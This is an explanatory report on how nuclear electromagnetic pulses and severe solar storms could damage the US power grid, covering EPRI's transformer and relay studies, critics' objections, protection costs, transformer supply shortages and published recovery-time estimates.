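EPRI began its research in 2016, after some groups urged regulators to make utilities adopt the military's protective measures. In its first public study, in February 2017, EPRI found that E3 could drive significant currents through tens of thousands of transformers but was unlikely on its own to cause widespread, long-lasting blackouts. In 2019, Horton put the number of transformers at risk of heat damage at only 3 to 14.

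The number is small mostly because of timing. In the US Department of Energy's published formula for E3's main phase, the field peaks after about 25 seconds, drops to zero within about a minute and then reverses at roughly half the strength. In the Norwegian test, tie plates took about five minutes to respond to a steady current. An E3 current can be several times larger than the one in that test, but it ends before most of the metal gets very hot.

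EPRI's *Updated Late-Time High-Altitude Electromagnetic Pulse (E3 HEMP) Transformer Thermal Assessment* (2022) repeated the calculation with better data. For each of 11 scenarios, the researchers calculated how the current in every large transformer would change over time. They didn't know the design of each transformer, so they fed its current into 89 thermal models and kept the hottest result. They compared this temperature with a limit that depended on the transformer's assumed condition. They assumed that the grid kept operating throughout, which is the worst case for heating.

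EPRI ran the study with two descriptions of E3. One came from Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons laboratory. The other combined the Department of Energy's waveform with the EMP Commission's map of the field, because the department had not published a map.

| | Los Alamos | Energy Department and EMP Commission |
|---|---|---|
| Peak field (volts per kilometre) | 35 | 50 |
| Reach | Strong over a much larger area | Peak covers about 1,000 square kilometres |
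| Direction of the field | Changes during the pulse | Fixed |
| Transformers at risk in the worst scenario | 49 | 8 |

Under the description with the higher peak, a sixth as many transformers are at risk. A circle of 1,000 square kilometres is about 36 kilometres across, so it covers at most a quarter of a 150-kilometre line. The current depends on the field along the whole line, as in the Irish storm simulations. The peak field, which both sides of the debate tend to quote, is therefore a poor guide to the damage.

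The increase to 49 came from a single transformer design among the 84 models that EPRI added since 2019. Without that design, the result was similar to the earlier one. Since EPRI applied every model to every transformer, 49 is probably too high if the design is rare. But EPRI's earlier studies used only five models, and the next 84 included one that was much more vulnerable, so other weak designs may be missing. EPRI concludes that the immediate failure of hundreds of large transformers is unlikely. It did not study how the grid would cope without the transformers that did fail.

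### Voltage collapse across several states

A grid can go down without losing any transformers, and EPRI considers this the more likely result of E3. EPRI's *Magnetohydrodynamic Electromagnetic Pulse Assessment of the Continental U.S. Electric Grid* (2017) simulated the first 112 seconds of the same 11 scenarios. At each step the model calculated the GIC, how much extra reactive power saturated transformers would draw, and how generators and customers' equipment would respond. Relays disconnected lines in the simulation, and generators dropped out when voltage or frequency went outside their limits. The model then recalculated the currents for the remaining grid.

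| Outcome | Scenarios |
|---|---|
| Probable collapse across several states or more | 5 |
| Possible collapse in an area no larger than about one state | 2 |
| No collapse found | 4 |

In the five worst scenarios, the program could no longer find a set of voltages that satisfied its equations, which EPRI treats as a sign of collapse. No scenario brought down the whole country, and the affected area was smaller than either the Eastern or the Western Interconnection, the two largest of the separately synchronised grids on the mainland. Every scenario, including the four without a collapse, cut off a lot of generation and demand over a large area.

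The study leaves out harmonics, which helped to disconnect Québec's voltage-support equipment in 1989, and any damage from E1. Both would make matters worse. Even in the scenarios without a regional collapse, the grid still needed automatic controls to balance supply and demand after the simulation ended, and E1 could disable those controls. The model also excluded automatic schemes that might have helped, such as extra switching and disconnecting customers to support the voltage.

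Utilities currently receive no warning of a HEMP attack, so operators would have no time to intervene. EPRI therefore focuses on equipment that blocks GIC or acts automatically, rather than on operating procedures like the one New Zealand used in 2024.

### What E1 does to relays

EPRI's laboratory work was mostly on digital protective relays. EPRI Journal's *New EPRI Research Outlines Possible Impacts and How to Protect Against Them* describes two kinds of test. In one, researchers exposed a relay directly to a simulated pulse. In the other, they injected voltage surges into its terminals, as the attached cables would in a real event. Both tests showed the level at which the relay failed or malfunctioned. A separate model estimated the surge that relays in different places would receive, and EPRI counted a relay as affected if its estimated surge was more than it could withstand.

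A moderately strong E1 would damage or disrupt relays at about 5% of the line terminals in an interconnection, and a more severe one at about 15%. A line terminal is the end of a transmission line, where its relays and circuit breakers are installed. Each line has at least two terminals, so if failures occurred at random, about 10% of lines would have an affected relay in the moderate case and about 28% in the severe one.

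An "affected" relay might restart and keep working, disconnect a healthy line, or fail to respond to a fault. EPRI says it doesn't know how damaged relays would behave in a real event. It simulated one case in which 215 randomly chosen terminals disconnected their lines at the same moment, and the grid was disturbed but stayed stable.

### The condition attached to a normal recovery

In April 2019, EPRI combined these results in a widely covered report. It found that E1 and E3 together could black out a region but not the whole country, and that transformer damage would be minimal. Horton told EPRI Journal that the findings did not support the belief in nationwide blackouts lasting for years.

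EPRI expects recovery to take about as long as after other large outages, "provided that mitigations specific to the initial pulse are deployed", according to Power Magazine's *EMP Threat Real but Limited, EPRI Says in Much-Anticipated Report*. The condition matters because hardly any American substations had this protection at the time. A black start needs working relays, control centres and communications, and the crews repairing them also need communications. EPRI found that damage to electronics could seriously slow recovery from an otherwise ordinary blackout.

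The report also covers only the transmission system, not power stations, the local distribution network, customers' equipment, or the gas and telecommunications networks that the grid relies on. "We don't want people to conclude that EPRI has solved the HEMP problem," Horton said. The omission of power stations matters to data-centre developers who are building their own gas-fired generation. Their sites would depend less on the transmission grid but would still need their generator controls and gas supply to survive E1.

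### The Task Force's objections

In August 2019, OTH Journal, an online publication on military operations, published a long critique of the synthesis. It came from participants in the Electromagnetic Defense Task Force, a group of more than 360 people from the armed forces, government, universities and industry. They praised EPRI's relay tests but advised against basing standards or protection decisions on the report, and recommended that government and industry use the EMP Commission's work instead. EPRI's later studies answer some of the objections.

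The critics' broadest complaint is that EPRI drew conclusions about the whole grid from a study of one part of it. They list power stations, distribution, communications, control systems and gas pipelines among the parts it left out. EPRI acknowledges the gap and says it plans to study these parts, but the critics are right that a study with these limits can't rule out a nationwide blackout, only one caused by the effects it modelled.

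The critics also think EPRI assumed too weak a pulse. It used E3 fields of 24 and 35 volts per kilometre, although the Commission had recommended 85 based on measurements. More generally, they argue that a study described as conservative should start from the worst published conditions and add a safety margin. EPRI's 2022 study partly addresses this by using 50 volts per kilometre, the value the Department of Energy had by then adopted for possible future threats (it adopted 25 for existing ones). The study found fewer transformers at risk than with the Los Alamos field, but the 50-volt field was strong only in a small area. EPRI has not shown what would happen if a field of 85 volts per kilometre covered as wide an area as the Los Alamos one.

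The disagreement over relays is easier to test. The relays in EPRI's tests malfunctioned at injected surges of 15 to 80 kilovolts, while those in the Commission's tests malfunctioned at 3 to 5 kilovolts. The Commission's tests took place in 2003 or earlier, so newer designs might explain part of the difference, but the choice of models or the test method might too. EPRI did not say which makes and models it tested or how common each is on the grid. If many relays now in service malfunction at 3 to 5 kilovolts, far more than 5% to 15% of line terminals would be affected.

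EPRI called the expected relay damage moderate, which critics dispute. They point to the blackout of August 2003, which began with power lines touching overgrown trees and cut off more than 70,000 megawatts in the Eastern Interconnection. EPRI expected a HEMP to cut off about 27,870 megawatts there, and the critics find it implausible that thousands of simultaneous failures would do less harm. The 2003 blackout is an imperfect comparison, because grids survive most line failures and computer problems had left operators unaware of what was happening. But the critics are right that one simulation with 215 random disconnections is too little evidence of stability, and EPRI itself called its finding on E1 inconclusive.

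The critics note that nobody has tested a large transformer at the currents E3 would produce. The highest currents in the field tests were about 67 amperes per phase. They add that EPRI considered only overheating and left out mechanical forces on the windings and electrical breakdown of the insulation. Both are real gaps. But solar storms have not proved, as the critics claim, that much weaker fields destroy large transformers. The transformer at Salem stayed in service through the 1989 storm, and the one that failed in Dunedin in 2001 was probably close to failure already.

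Their most important objection concerns the interaction of E1 and E3. Some engineers expect a voltage collapse to protect the transformers, because it cuts off the power that saturates them. But cutting off the power may require circuit breakers to open. A breaker stops an alternating current when the current passes through zero, which happens 100 or 120 times a second. If E3 adds a large enough direct current, the total may never reach zero, and the arc between the breaker's contacts keeps burning. Relays damaged by E1 may also fail to signal the breakers to open.

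This objection weakens EPRI's count of overheated transformers less than it first appears to, because EPRI had already assumed that the grid stayed up and no transformer was disconnected. Broken relays and breakers would therefore not raise the count. They would matter in a short circuit, when a transformer feeding the fault carries many times its normal current and can tear itself apart or burn if nothing disconnects it. EPRI's studies do not estimate how many transformers would be lost this way, and this is the part of the Commission's case that they address least.

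The critics also say that EPRI ignored the supply of spare relays, the specialists needed to program them, and the vehicles and fuel needed to reach each site. Even if only a moderate percentage of devices failed, repairs could take a long time, because the failures could number in the thousands and be spread over half a continent.

Finally, the critics question EPRI's independence, because utilities fund it and would pay for any protection that regulators required. EPRI says it aims to give utilities and regulators a technical basis for decisions, and its report did recommend new protection against E1. The critique itself lists no authors, and it repeatedly judges EPRI by the Commission's findings, which are part of what is in dispute.

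### Shielding and surge protection

Engineers protect electronics from E1 by keeping the pulse out of the building and stopping the surge that arrives along cables. A Faraday cage, a continuous metal enclosure connected to earth, keeps the pulse out. It must have almost no gaps, and Idaho National Laboratory warns that an open door or a newly added cable can defeat it.

Schweitzer Engineering Laboratories, a relay manufacturer, tested control buildings designed to meet a military standard and found that they weakened electromagnetic fields by 30 to 40 decibels on average, or a factor of about 30 to 100. The reduction was only 10 to 20 decibels, or a factor of about 3 to 10, at doors, cable entries and ventilation louvres. A peak field of 50,000 volts per metre would therefore fall to 500 to 1,600 behind a typical wall but only to 5,000 to 16,000 near a door. According to the Task Force critics,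 the Commission's data show that 3,000 to 5,000 volts per metre can disable some electronic systems.

Cables with a metal shield earthed at both ends pick up less of the pulse, and optical fibre picks up almost none because it doesn't conduct electricity. Filters and surge protectors at the relay's terminals divert the rest to earth if they act fast enough. Ordinary lightning arresters are built for a slower surge and may respond too late to E1, though they give some protection if utilities install them close to the equipment. EPRI recommends that utilities keep spare relays and communication devices in storage.

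EPRI's *High-Altitude Electromagnetic Pulse Hardening Pilot Projects* describes attempts to install such protection at 19 American substations. By November 2020, 14 projects had moved from site assessment to design, and one was in service. In that project, the Texas utility CenterPoint Energy placed its relays in a shielded module inside the control building. Shielded boxes at the circuit breakers convert measurements into light signals, which optical fibres carry to the module. The module withstood a simulated pulse of 50,000 volts per metre in EPRI's test.

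Idaho National Laboratory reports that filters designed for E1 and E2 made the effects of E3 worse in experiments, and it calls for testing protective measures against all three phases together. It says the government should run these tests because they are too risky and costly for private utilities. Devices that block GIC at a transformer's neutral protect against both E3 and solar storms, so they are easier to justify than equipment that is useful only after a nuclear attack.

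### What protection would cost

Supporters of the Commission argue that utilities could protect the grid for a small fraction of what a long blackout would cost. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Electromagnetic Pulse*, a series of studies for federal agencies, found that the necessary technology either exists or could be developed, but the price is less clear. Horton says that military protective measures are very expensive and were never designed for substations. Idaho National Laboratory considers it impractical to protect everything and recommends starting with the equipment needed for a black start, large power stations and hard-to-replace transmission equipment.

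The laboratory roughly estimated the cost of assessing what protection each site needs. It assumed that a team of specialists would spend a week at each of about 7,300 power stations and 650 substations, at $100,000 per site. The total is about $795 million, excluding shielding and filters, and 50 teams would need a little over three years. The cost could fall if results from one site applied to others with a similar layout. Protecting a new building also costs much less than retrofitting an old one, which is an advantage for the substations that utilities are now building for data centres.

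GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2018), a study by the US Congress's audit office, found that American utilities had spent relatively little on protection against solar storms and HEMP. Utilities can generally pass the cost of solar storm protection on to customers, but regulators were less sure about HEMP because they knew less about the risk. Independent owners of power stations have no guarantee of recovering the cost because they sell electricity in a competitive market. Of 11 electricity suppliers that answered GAO's questions about HEMP, only three had studied its effects on their own networks, and two had built or planned resistant features in new control centres.

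### Newer government figures and what stays secret

A presidential order in March 2019 directed federal agencies to share technical data on EMP with industry and to set benchmarks for its strength. The Department of Energy's memo of January 2021, the source of the 25 and 50 volts per kilometre, gave utilities an official E3 waveform to use in their own models. Those values are well below the Commission's 85 volts per kilometre, so the dispute over how strong a field to plan for remains unsettled. EPRI wants future benchmarks to also include a map of the field, because how far the pulse extended mattered more than its peak in the 2022 results.

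In 2020, EPRI also started to study how E1 affects the telecommunications systems that grid operators use, and planned to continue into 2022. For the Department of Energy, it was testing the instruments and controls of black-start generators. The results matter for EPRI's forecast of a normal recovery, because a region without working black-start generators would have to wait for power from its neighbours.

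Much of the detailed information about the threat remains classified. Idaho National Laboratory found that utilities could not judge what level of pulse to protect against, because people without a security clearance had little access to the data. The Task Force critics say Los Alamos had not published the calculation behind its 35 volts per kilometre or submitted it for outside expert review. Military reports on how equipment responded to simulated pulses are also largely unavailable, so engineers outside government can't easily check whether EPRI's or the Commission's figure for the surge that disables a relay is more realistic.

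## Why a large transformer takes months or years to replace

If a solar storm or a nuclear pulse destroys a large transformer and there is no spare, the owner needs a new one. US utilities now typically wait more than two years for delivery, although a factory can build a large transformer in well under a year. The rest of the wait is mostly for a production slot and scarce parts. A government could move urgent orders to the front of the queue, but that would do little to shorten manufacturing.

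### Choosing a manufacturer and a design

A utility has to approve manufacturers before it asks them for bids. It audits their factories and quality checks, which can take several years, according to the US Department of Energy's *Large Power Transformers and the U.S. Electric Grid* (2014). The utility then sends out its specifications, and each approved manufacturer works out a design and a price.

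A large transformer's design has to match the voltages on both sides of the substation, the power the transformer must carry and the space available. It also needs the right impedance, which determines how transformers running side by side share the load. Engineers weigh the cost of more steel and copper against the electricity that a cheaper design would waste. Manufacturers build only about 1.3 transformers per design on average, which means few can take another's place.

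In an emergency, a utility could skip much of this by ordering a copy of an existing transformer from its manufacturer. Many American utilities have agreements of two to five years with one manufacturer, and later units under these agreements arrive faster than the first. Old transformers are harder to copy because the original manufacturer may have closed or changed its methods. In 2014, the average large transformer in the United States was 38 to 40 years old.

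### Building it

Workers first stack the core from thin sheets of grain-oriented electrical steel, whose crystals line up so that the metal magnetises easily in one direction and wastes little energy. A transformer rated at 300 to 500 megavolt-amperes needs about 77 to 100 tonnes of this steel.

Workers wind insulated copper conductors into coils, largely by hand because the coils differ from one design to the next. They fit the coils around the core and then dry the assembly, usually by heating it in a vacuum, because the paper insulation absorbs moisture from the air and damp paper can't withstand high voltages. The steel tank has to be ready before drying ends, or the insulation will start to absorb water again. Workers do the final assembly in a very clean area, because a little dust can impair the finished transformer. Engineers then test the voltage ratio, power rating and impedance.

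The Department of Energy says a large transformer takes more than six months to manufacture. Extra shifts could speed up the winding if the factory had enough trained people. Drying time depends on how fast water leaves thick insulation, so less time can be saved there. A manufacturer that cut drying short or skipped tests would risk a failure when the utility switched the transformer on.

A single missing part can delay the whole transformer. Bushings, the insulated terminals that carry the high-voltage conductors through the tank wall, took up to five months to obtain in 2014. They now take two years, according to *Can U.S. High-Voltage Grid Equipment Supply Keep Pace With 765-kV Expansion* (Patel, 2026). After a disaster, crews might salvage bushings from transformers with burnt windings, but most bushings are custom-made for one transformer.

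### Moving and installing it

Large transformers weigh roughly 90 to 370 tonnes. One of the heaviest, a 750-megavolt-ampere unit for 765 kilovolts, is about 14 metres high and 17 metres wide when complete. Before transport, workers drain the oil and remove the radiators and bushings, but the rest can still weigh two or three times the roughly 90 tonnes that a railway wagon normally carries.

Large transformers usually travel by rail on a Schnabel car, a wagon in two halves that hold the transformer between them. North America had only about 30 of these cars in 2014. On the road, one type of transporter has 192 wheels and fills two lanes. The haulier needs a permit from every state on the route, and officials may have to inspect the bridges first. At the substation, crews often have to pour a concrete base before they can reassemble the transformer, fill it with oil and test it.

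The table shows the stages with published times and how far an emergency could shorten them.

| Stage | Usual time | In an emergency |
|---|---|---|
| Approving a manufacturer | Up to several years | A utility could use a company it already knows |
| Obtaining bushings | 5 months in 2014, 2 years in 2026 | Stocks, salvage or priority over other buyers might help |
| Manufacturing | More than 6 months | Extra shifts would save some time |
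| Transport and installation | 2 months or more | Faster permits and ready-made bases would save weeks |

### How the wait grew

According to the Department of Energy, the average lead time, from order to delivery, was 5 to 12 months for American factories and 6 to 16 months for foreign ones in 2010, soon after a recession. The department warned that the wait could reach 18 to 24 months when demand was high, and five years in extreme cases, if a manufacturer couldn't get parts or had to do a lot of new engineering.

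High demand for large transformers is now normal. A survey by the consulting firm Wood Mackenzie in the second quarter of 2025 found average lead times of 128 weeks (about 29 months) for power transformers and 144 weeks (about 33 months) for generator step-up units, which raise the voltage at power stations. *Transformers in 2026*, an article in the trade magazine POWER, reports the survey and Wood Mackenzie's estimate that the supply of power transformers would fall 30% short of demand in 2025.

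The largest units take even longer. Analysts at the accounting firm PwC, cited in ESS News' *US transformer market faces severe supply constraints* (2026), put the wait for high-capacity units at up to four years. Industry trackers put it at three to five years for the biggest units, up from 24 to 30 months before the boom, according to The Next Web's *US power firms scramble for transformers and turbines*. The earlier figure of 24 to 30 months is much higher than the Department of Energy's averages, probably because it covers only the biggest units.

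Very little of the increase in lead times comes from slower manufacturing. If a transformer takes six to nine months to build, about 20 months of a 128-week wait pass before work begins. The short lead times of 2010 are therefore the better guide to how fast a factory could deliver an urgent order for a familiar design if it already had the parts.

### Is the shortage real?

Patrick Tarver, a broker who supplies transformers from factories in several countries, told POWER that there is no shortage. He says he can deliver a standard substation transformer of any voltage class 12 to 14 months after the customer approves the initial drawings. He blames long waits on utilities' rules about whom they may buy from.

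Tarver profits when buyers look beyond the big manufacturers, and POWER could not confirm how common such offers are. Utilities also have good reason to be strict, since a poorly built transformer can fail and disable its substation. But the claim is plausible for standard designs, so after a disaster a government could help utilities approve unfamiliar factories quickly.

Duplicate orders make the shortage hard to measure. Some buyers reserve places with several suppliers, so part of the queue will disappear when they cancel the extra orders. Others pay for production slots before they have chosen a site. Reserved slots could be useful in an emergency, because a factory can reassign a slot more easily than it can convert a half-built transformer for another customer.

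### What caused it

Demand rose much faster than manufacturers had planned for. Wood Mackenzie estimates, cited in POWER, show that demand grew 116% for substation transformers and 274% for generator step-up units from 2019 to 2025. The second figure would mean that demand nearly quadrupled, but Fortune's *America’s grid upgrade hinges on a 400-ton machine designed in the 1800s* (2026) says it nearly tripled. New solar farms, wind farms and data centres all need their own transformers, and utilities are also replacing worn-out units.

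Transformer prices had risen 80% since the start of the pandemic, according to *Addressing the Critical Shortage of Power Transformers* (2024), a draft report by NIAC, a council that advises the US president on infrastructure.

In 2010, only six American factories made power transformers rated at 60 megavolt-amperes or more, and they met about 15% of national demand. Four new or expanded plants had opened by 2013, but imports still make up most of the supply, according to *A Transformer Shortage Threatens the Age of Electricity* (Gordon, 2026). US tariffs have raised the prices of imported transformers and of the steel and copper that domestic factories need. The country had two producers of grain-oriented steel in 2013 and now has one.

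Researchers at Johns Hopkins University modelled how materials would limit the supply of grid equipment over the next four years. If demand stays high, the United States will be almost 15% short of transformers, and data centres could cause up to two-thirds of the total shortfall in grid equipment. A trade disruption that cut materials from unstable trading partners by up to 70% would widen the transformer gap to about 25%. If demand grows modestly, transformer supply would be sufficient. Tuddenham (2026), in *JPMorgan pegs the U.S. grid fix at $1 trillion*, reports that shortages start in 2027 in the model, whereas Wood Mackenzie found a large one in 2025. The two probably define a shortage differently, so neither percentage is a reliable count of missing transformers.

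### The new factories

Manufacturers have committed nearly $2 billion to new or larger North American plants since 2023. Hitachi Energy is spending $457 million on a plant in South Boston, Virginia, which should be the country's largest factory for large power transformers when it opens in 2028. It is also spending 270 million Canadian dollars to nearly triple its output of large units at Varennes, Quebec. Siemens Energy expects to start production at its first American plant for large transformers, in Charlotte, North Carolina, in early 2027. HD Hyundai Electric planned to raise its American output by 30% by 2026.

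Not all of this investment will increase the supply of the large transformers that worry grid planners. Hitachi's planned factory in Mississippi will make units of 10 to 160 megavolt-amperes for up to 230 kilovolts (Walton 2026, *Hitachi to double US production of small and medium-sized power transformers*), and only the top of that range counts as large. Much of the other investment is in the small transformers that serve streets and buildings.

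Gordon expects the shortage to last through 2030. Even after it ends, manufacturers will have little reason to keep spare capacity for a disaster, because an idle factory loses money in a business with thin margins. Extra plants would help after a storm mainly by increasing the number of orders that manufacturers could postpone to make room for urgent ones.

### Moving to the front of the queue

The US government could use the Defense Production Act, a law from 1950, to make domestic factories fill emergency orders first. The first copies of familiar designs might then leave the factory after about six months. But priority doesn't increase output, so the wait for the last transformer also depends on how many failed:

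Months until the last unit is ready ≈ months to build one + units lost ÷ units finished per month

Suppose a transformer takes six months to build and the available factories can finish 15 suitable ones a month. If the factories filled no other orders, even to replace transformers that had failed for ordinary reasons, replacing 20 lost units would take a little over seven months and replacing 200 would take about 19. Transport and installation could add two months or more, though crews could install many units at the same time.

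Steel supply would probably not be the tightest limit worldwide. Two hundred transformers of 300 to 500 megavolt-amperes would need 15,000 to 20,000 tonnes of core steel, about 1% of the 1.5 million tonnes of grain-oriented steel that countries exported in 2012. The Department of Energy cautions that only a few producers make the high-permeability grades that large transformers generally use, so a buyer might have to accept a less efficient core. Rail transport should also be fast enough. If each of 30 Schnabel cars made one trip a month, they could deliver 200 transformers in about seven months, faster than the factories in this example could build them.

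Depending on imports is a bigger weakness in a solar storm than in most other disasters. The US government can't legally require foreign factories to fill American orders first, and a great storm would affect much of the world, so South Korea or Germany might need the transformers its own factories make. A blackout could also stop the factories and steel mills. A nuclear pulse would cover a smaller area and leave more of the world's factories working, although a war could close the shipping routes.

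### Spares and sharing programmes

Spares avoid the wait for manufacturing. Stiegemeier, an engineer at ABB, writes in *RecX* (about 2015) that many utilities keep spares, often beside the transformers they would replace, but rarely more than one per substation. Stiegemeier sees this location as a weakness because an attacker could destroy both transformers. The location matters much less in a solar storm or E3, because a disconnected spare carries no GIC.

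One spare protects a substation well when failures are scattered. Suppose a substation keeps one spare for its set of three single-phase transformers. If each of the three has a 10% chance of failing, independently of the others, the chance that at least one fails is 27%, but the chance that two or more fail, which is more than the spare can cover, is only about 3%. If each has a 50% chance of failing, the spare reduces the risk of a long outage only from about 88% to 50%. In reality, the spare would help less than calculated here, because the three units usually share a design and receive the same GIC, so they would tend to fail together.

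Utilities also pool spares. The Edison Electric Institute, the trade association of investor-owned utilities, has run a sharing programme since 2006 in which members agree to sell each other transformers if the president declares an emergency after a terrorist attack. After a solar storm, their help would be voluntary. Grid Assurance, a company that several utilities set up, keeps transformers in warehouses for subscribers and covers solar storms as well as attacks. Gordon recommends that the federal government help smaller utilities join such programmes.

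Congress also asked the Department of Energy in 2015 for a plan for a federal transformer reserve, and in 2017 the department recommended relying on the industry's own programmes. Gordon thinks a useful government reserve would be very difficult to create because transformers differ so much from site to site. Stocking only the most common types would avoid some of that difficulty, but transformers are already in short supply, so each one bought for the reserve would delay a new substation.

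### The six-day trial

A recovery transformer is a spare designed for quick transport and use at many sites. The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) tested one with ABB, EPRI and CenterPoint Energy in March 2012. ABB's prototype, called RecX, consisted of three single-phase transformers of 200 megavolt-amperes each that convert between 345 and 138 kilovolts, the most common pair of voltages for large American transformers. Three smaller units are easier to move than one large one, and heat-resistant insulation made them more compact.

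Stiegemeier, who led the design, gives a timeline of the trial. Crews took the units from storage in St Louis on a Monday morning and loaded them onto trailers that could use ordinary interstate highways. The trailers reached Houston, more than 900 miles away, by Tuesday evening. Assembly began on Wednesday, with crews working 12 to 14 hours a day, and CenterPoint energised the transformer on Saturday evening. The design didn't need a crane for unloading, and one unit came with its own base, so crews didn't have to wait for concrete to set under it. The operation took 5 days, 10 hours and 10 minutes. DHS S&T's *Recovery Transformer (RecX)*, a statement by the department's science directorate, compares this with two months or more by conventional methods.

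The transformer came through a year of monitoring and was still working in late 2015, so speed did not noticeably reduce quality. But the trial was a rehearsal with a known destination and experienced crews, and the roads, fuel supply and telephones all worked. It also involved only one substation, and if 50 needed transformers in the same week, there would not be enough special trailers and trained crews.

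The trial also started with transformers that ABB had already built. Stiegemeier notes that a new RecX would still take several months to manufacture. EPRI proposed storing such units centrally, ready to send anywhere, but someone would have to pay for them in advance.

Utilities use transformers on trailers to cover repairs at smaller substations, but these generally carry too little power to replace a large unit. In 2021, a Mississippi utility began using a transformer from General Electric and its partner Prolec with adjustable impedance, which lets it work at different sites. Such a transformer could replace several models, so a company with a mixed fleet could keep fewer spares.

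### If many units failed at once

Existing spares could probably replace most of the 3 to 14 transformers that would overheat after E3 in EPRI's main estimate, if the voltages matched and crews could reach the sites. There would be far too few spares if all 216 of Kappenman's at-risk transformers failed. Utilities would then have to choose which substations to restore first and look for usable transformers elsewhere.

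While waiting for replacements, a utility could move transformers from lightly loaded substations to vital ones, or run a substation on the units that survived and limit how much power customers use. Repair shops could rewind some damaged transformers, though that also takes skilled workers, copper and drying time. Developers have started refurbishing old units while they wait for new ones, which shows that retired transformers have some value as a reserve but also leaves fewer of them for an emergency.

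New transformers waiting at construction sites are another source of replacements. Data-centre developers have ordered many of them early, and some would fit a damaged public substation. Without government intervention, however, data-centre companies may get new transformers before utilities do. Yury Dvorkin, who led the Johns Hopkins study, expects suppliers to deliver first to "whoever can pay the highest premium", and asks whether that will be a small utility or a big data-centre company.

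## Estimates of recovery time, from hours to years

Published estimates of how long a severe solar storm or nuclear pulse could disrupt the power supply range from a few hours to ten years. Some give the time until most customers have electricity again, while others give the time until the grid is as strong as before, which could be years later.

### How operators restart a dead grid

When a whole grid has lost power, operators open circuit breakers to split it into sections that they can energise one at a time. They also have to find out which equipment still works.

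Most large power stations can't start without outside electricity. A 1,000-megawatt coal unit needs tens of megawatts for its pumps, fans and mills before it can generate. A hydroelectric station needs only enough power to open its gates and magnetise its generator, which a battery or small diesel engine can supply. A black start therefore usually begins with hydroelectric stations and small gas turbines. Operators use power from these plants to energise a line to a larger station, which starts its machinery and then helps to start the next.

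Engineers call each of these small working grids an island. Generation has to match demand at every moment, so operators reconnect customers in blocks as generators start. Reconnecting a district that needs 20 megawatts raises demand by 10% on a 200-megawatt island but by only 0.05% on a 40,000-megawatt grid. If a block is too big for the island, the frequency drops until relays disconnect the generators, and operators have to start the island again. Long lines with few customers push the voltage up, sometimes far enough to trip equipment.

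Several islands usually grow at once. To join two, operators match their voltages, adjust the speed of one slightly until the alternating currents are in step, and close a breaker between them. This is called resynchronising, and a badly timed connection can damage generators. Each join makes the grid steadier, so restoration starts slowly and then speeds up. A neighbouring grid that still has power helps greatly because it can supply the dead region steadily from the border.

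### What can stall a restart

A solar storm can last more than a day, so operators may have to restart the grid while it continues. Every line they energise gives GIC a new path, and a newly restarted section of the grid has few generators to meet the extra demand for reactive power. Operators also need to know what caused the collapse. In Québec in 1989, they took more than an hour to realise that it was a geomagnetic storm, according to an abstract in the US National Research Council's workshop report *Severe Space Weather Events* (2008).

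Batteries at each substation power its relays and circuit breakers, often for about eight hours. Once the batteries run out, operators can't switch the substation remotely and crews have to bring generators, which can further delay a slow restart.

Damaged relays are a greater obstacle during a black start than in normal operation, because early on there may be only one route from a working generator to the next power station. EPRI estimated that E1 would affect relays at 5% to 15% of line terminals. If the route has five lines, and therefore ten terminals, and relays fail at random, the chance that no terminal is affected is about 60% at the lower rate and 20% at the higher one. Operators plan alternative routes, and crews can bypass some failed relays, but each workaround takes time. EPRI expects a normal recovery if utilities have protected these devices beforehand.

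Fuel shortages and communication failures can also delay recovery. Gas turbines need pipeline pressure, and some of the compressors that maintain it run on electricity. When the Texas grid came within minutes of total collapse in February 2021, frozen equipment and gas shortages had disabled several of its black-start generators at various times. Crews need telephones or radios to coordinate switching, and diesel for their vehicles and generators. The National Research Council lists transport, communications and banking among the services that a long outage would disrupt, and grid operators rely on all three.

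### Working around a lost transformer

Utilities design transmission grids to survive the loss of any one large component without cutting off customers. Operators can usually send power around a single failed transformer, through others at the same substation or through neighbouring substations. Further losses quickly reduce these options.

Suppose a substation has three transformers that can each carry 400 megawatts, and it supplies a city that needs 800 megawatts at peak times. If one transformer fails, the other two can meet the full demand. If two fail, the last one supplies 400 megawatts and neighbouring substations might provide another 200 over lower-voltage lines, which leaves the city a quarter short at peak times. The utility could then cut off each district in turn, and at night, when demand might fall to 500 megawatts, everyone could have power. If all three fail, the city has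 only the 200 megawatts from neighbouring substations.

Six transformer failures spread over six such substations would cut nobody off, but six at two neighbouring substations could black out both areas. *Space Weather*, a summary of the hazard to the United States, also states that the concentration of damaged transformers matters more than their total number. It cites Lloyd's, the London insurance market, which found that the corridor from Washington to New York has the highest risk of outages from a solar storm.

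Rerouting also has limits because some of the transformers that Kappenman considered at risk connect power stations to the grid. Losing one of these removes the station's output, which other generators must replace. Transformers from New England to Pennsylvania vary so much in voltage and design that Kappenman called sharing spares there "a largely unworkable concept".

### The estimates side by side

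Edward Oughton, who led the C-SWIM study of American transformers, gave one of the shortest estimates. He told CNN in September 2026 that outages after a 250-year storm could last "from hours to days to weeks", as quoted in Slashdot's *Where a Massive Solar Storm Could Take Down the US Power Grid* (2026). In *Solar storm risk to the north American electric grid* (2013), Lloyd's expected much longer outages from a storm like the one in 1859. Schulte in den Bäumen and colleagues (2014), whose work Verma and colleagues review, modelled the economic effects of a storm like the one in 1989. The table compares these estimates with NERC's from 2012, the workshop's from 2008 and the EMP Commission's.

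| Source | Time without normal power | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| NERC | Hours to days after a voltage collapse; months where transformers need replacing | Mostly old or vulnerable transformers fail |
| Oughton | Hours to weeks | Duration depends on damage, spares and alternative routes |
| Schulte in den Bäumen and colleagues | 1 year | The worst-hit areas lose 10% of their supply until new transformers arrive |
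| Lloyd's | Up to 1–2 years, for 20–40 million people | Duration depends largely on the supply of spares |
| National Research Council workshop | 4–10 years for full recovery | More than 300 large transformers are at risk |
| EMP Commission | A year or more | Electronics and transformers fail across the country |

Oughton's range is a judgement, because C-SWIM calculates losses per day and does not model restoration. The range is reasonable for places with spare transformers or alternative routes. Its upper end looks optimistic for a substation that has lost most of its transformers, because a new one now takes more than two years to arrive. Sidder (2026, *The economic costs of solar storms*) reports that the C-SWIM researchers want future work to cover cascading failures and a storm that strikes during a heat wave or hurricane, when crews and spare capacity would already be scarce.

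Electricity companies tend to expect less damage. Of the 13 American and Canadian suppliers GAO interviewed for its 2018 study, 11 had assessed their exposure to solar storms, and six of those expected relatively small effects. Companies know their own equipment better than any outside modeller, but one that studies only its own network can miss a collapse that starts in another network.

### Where "four to ten years" came from

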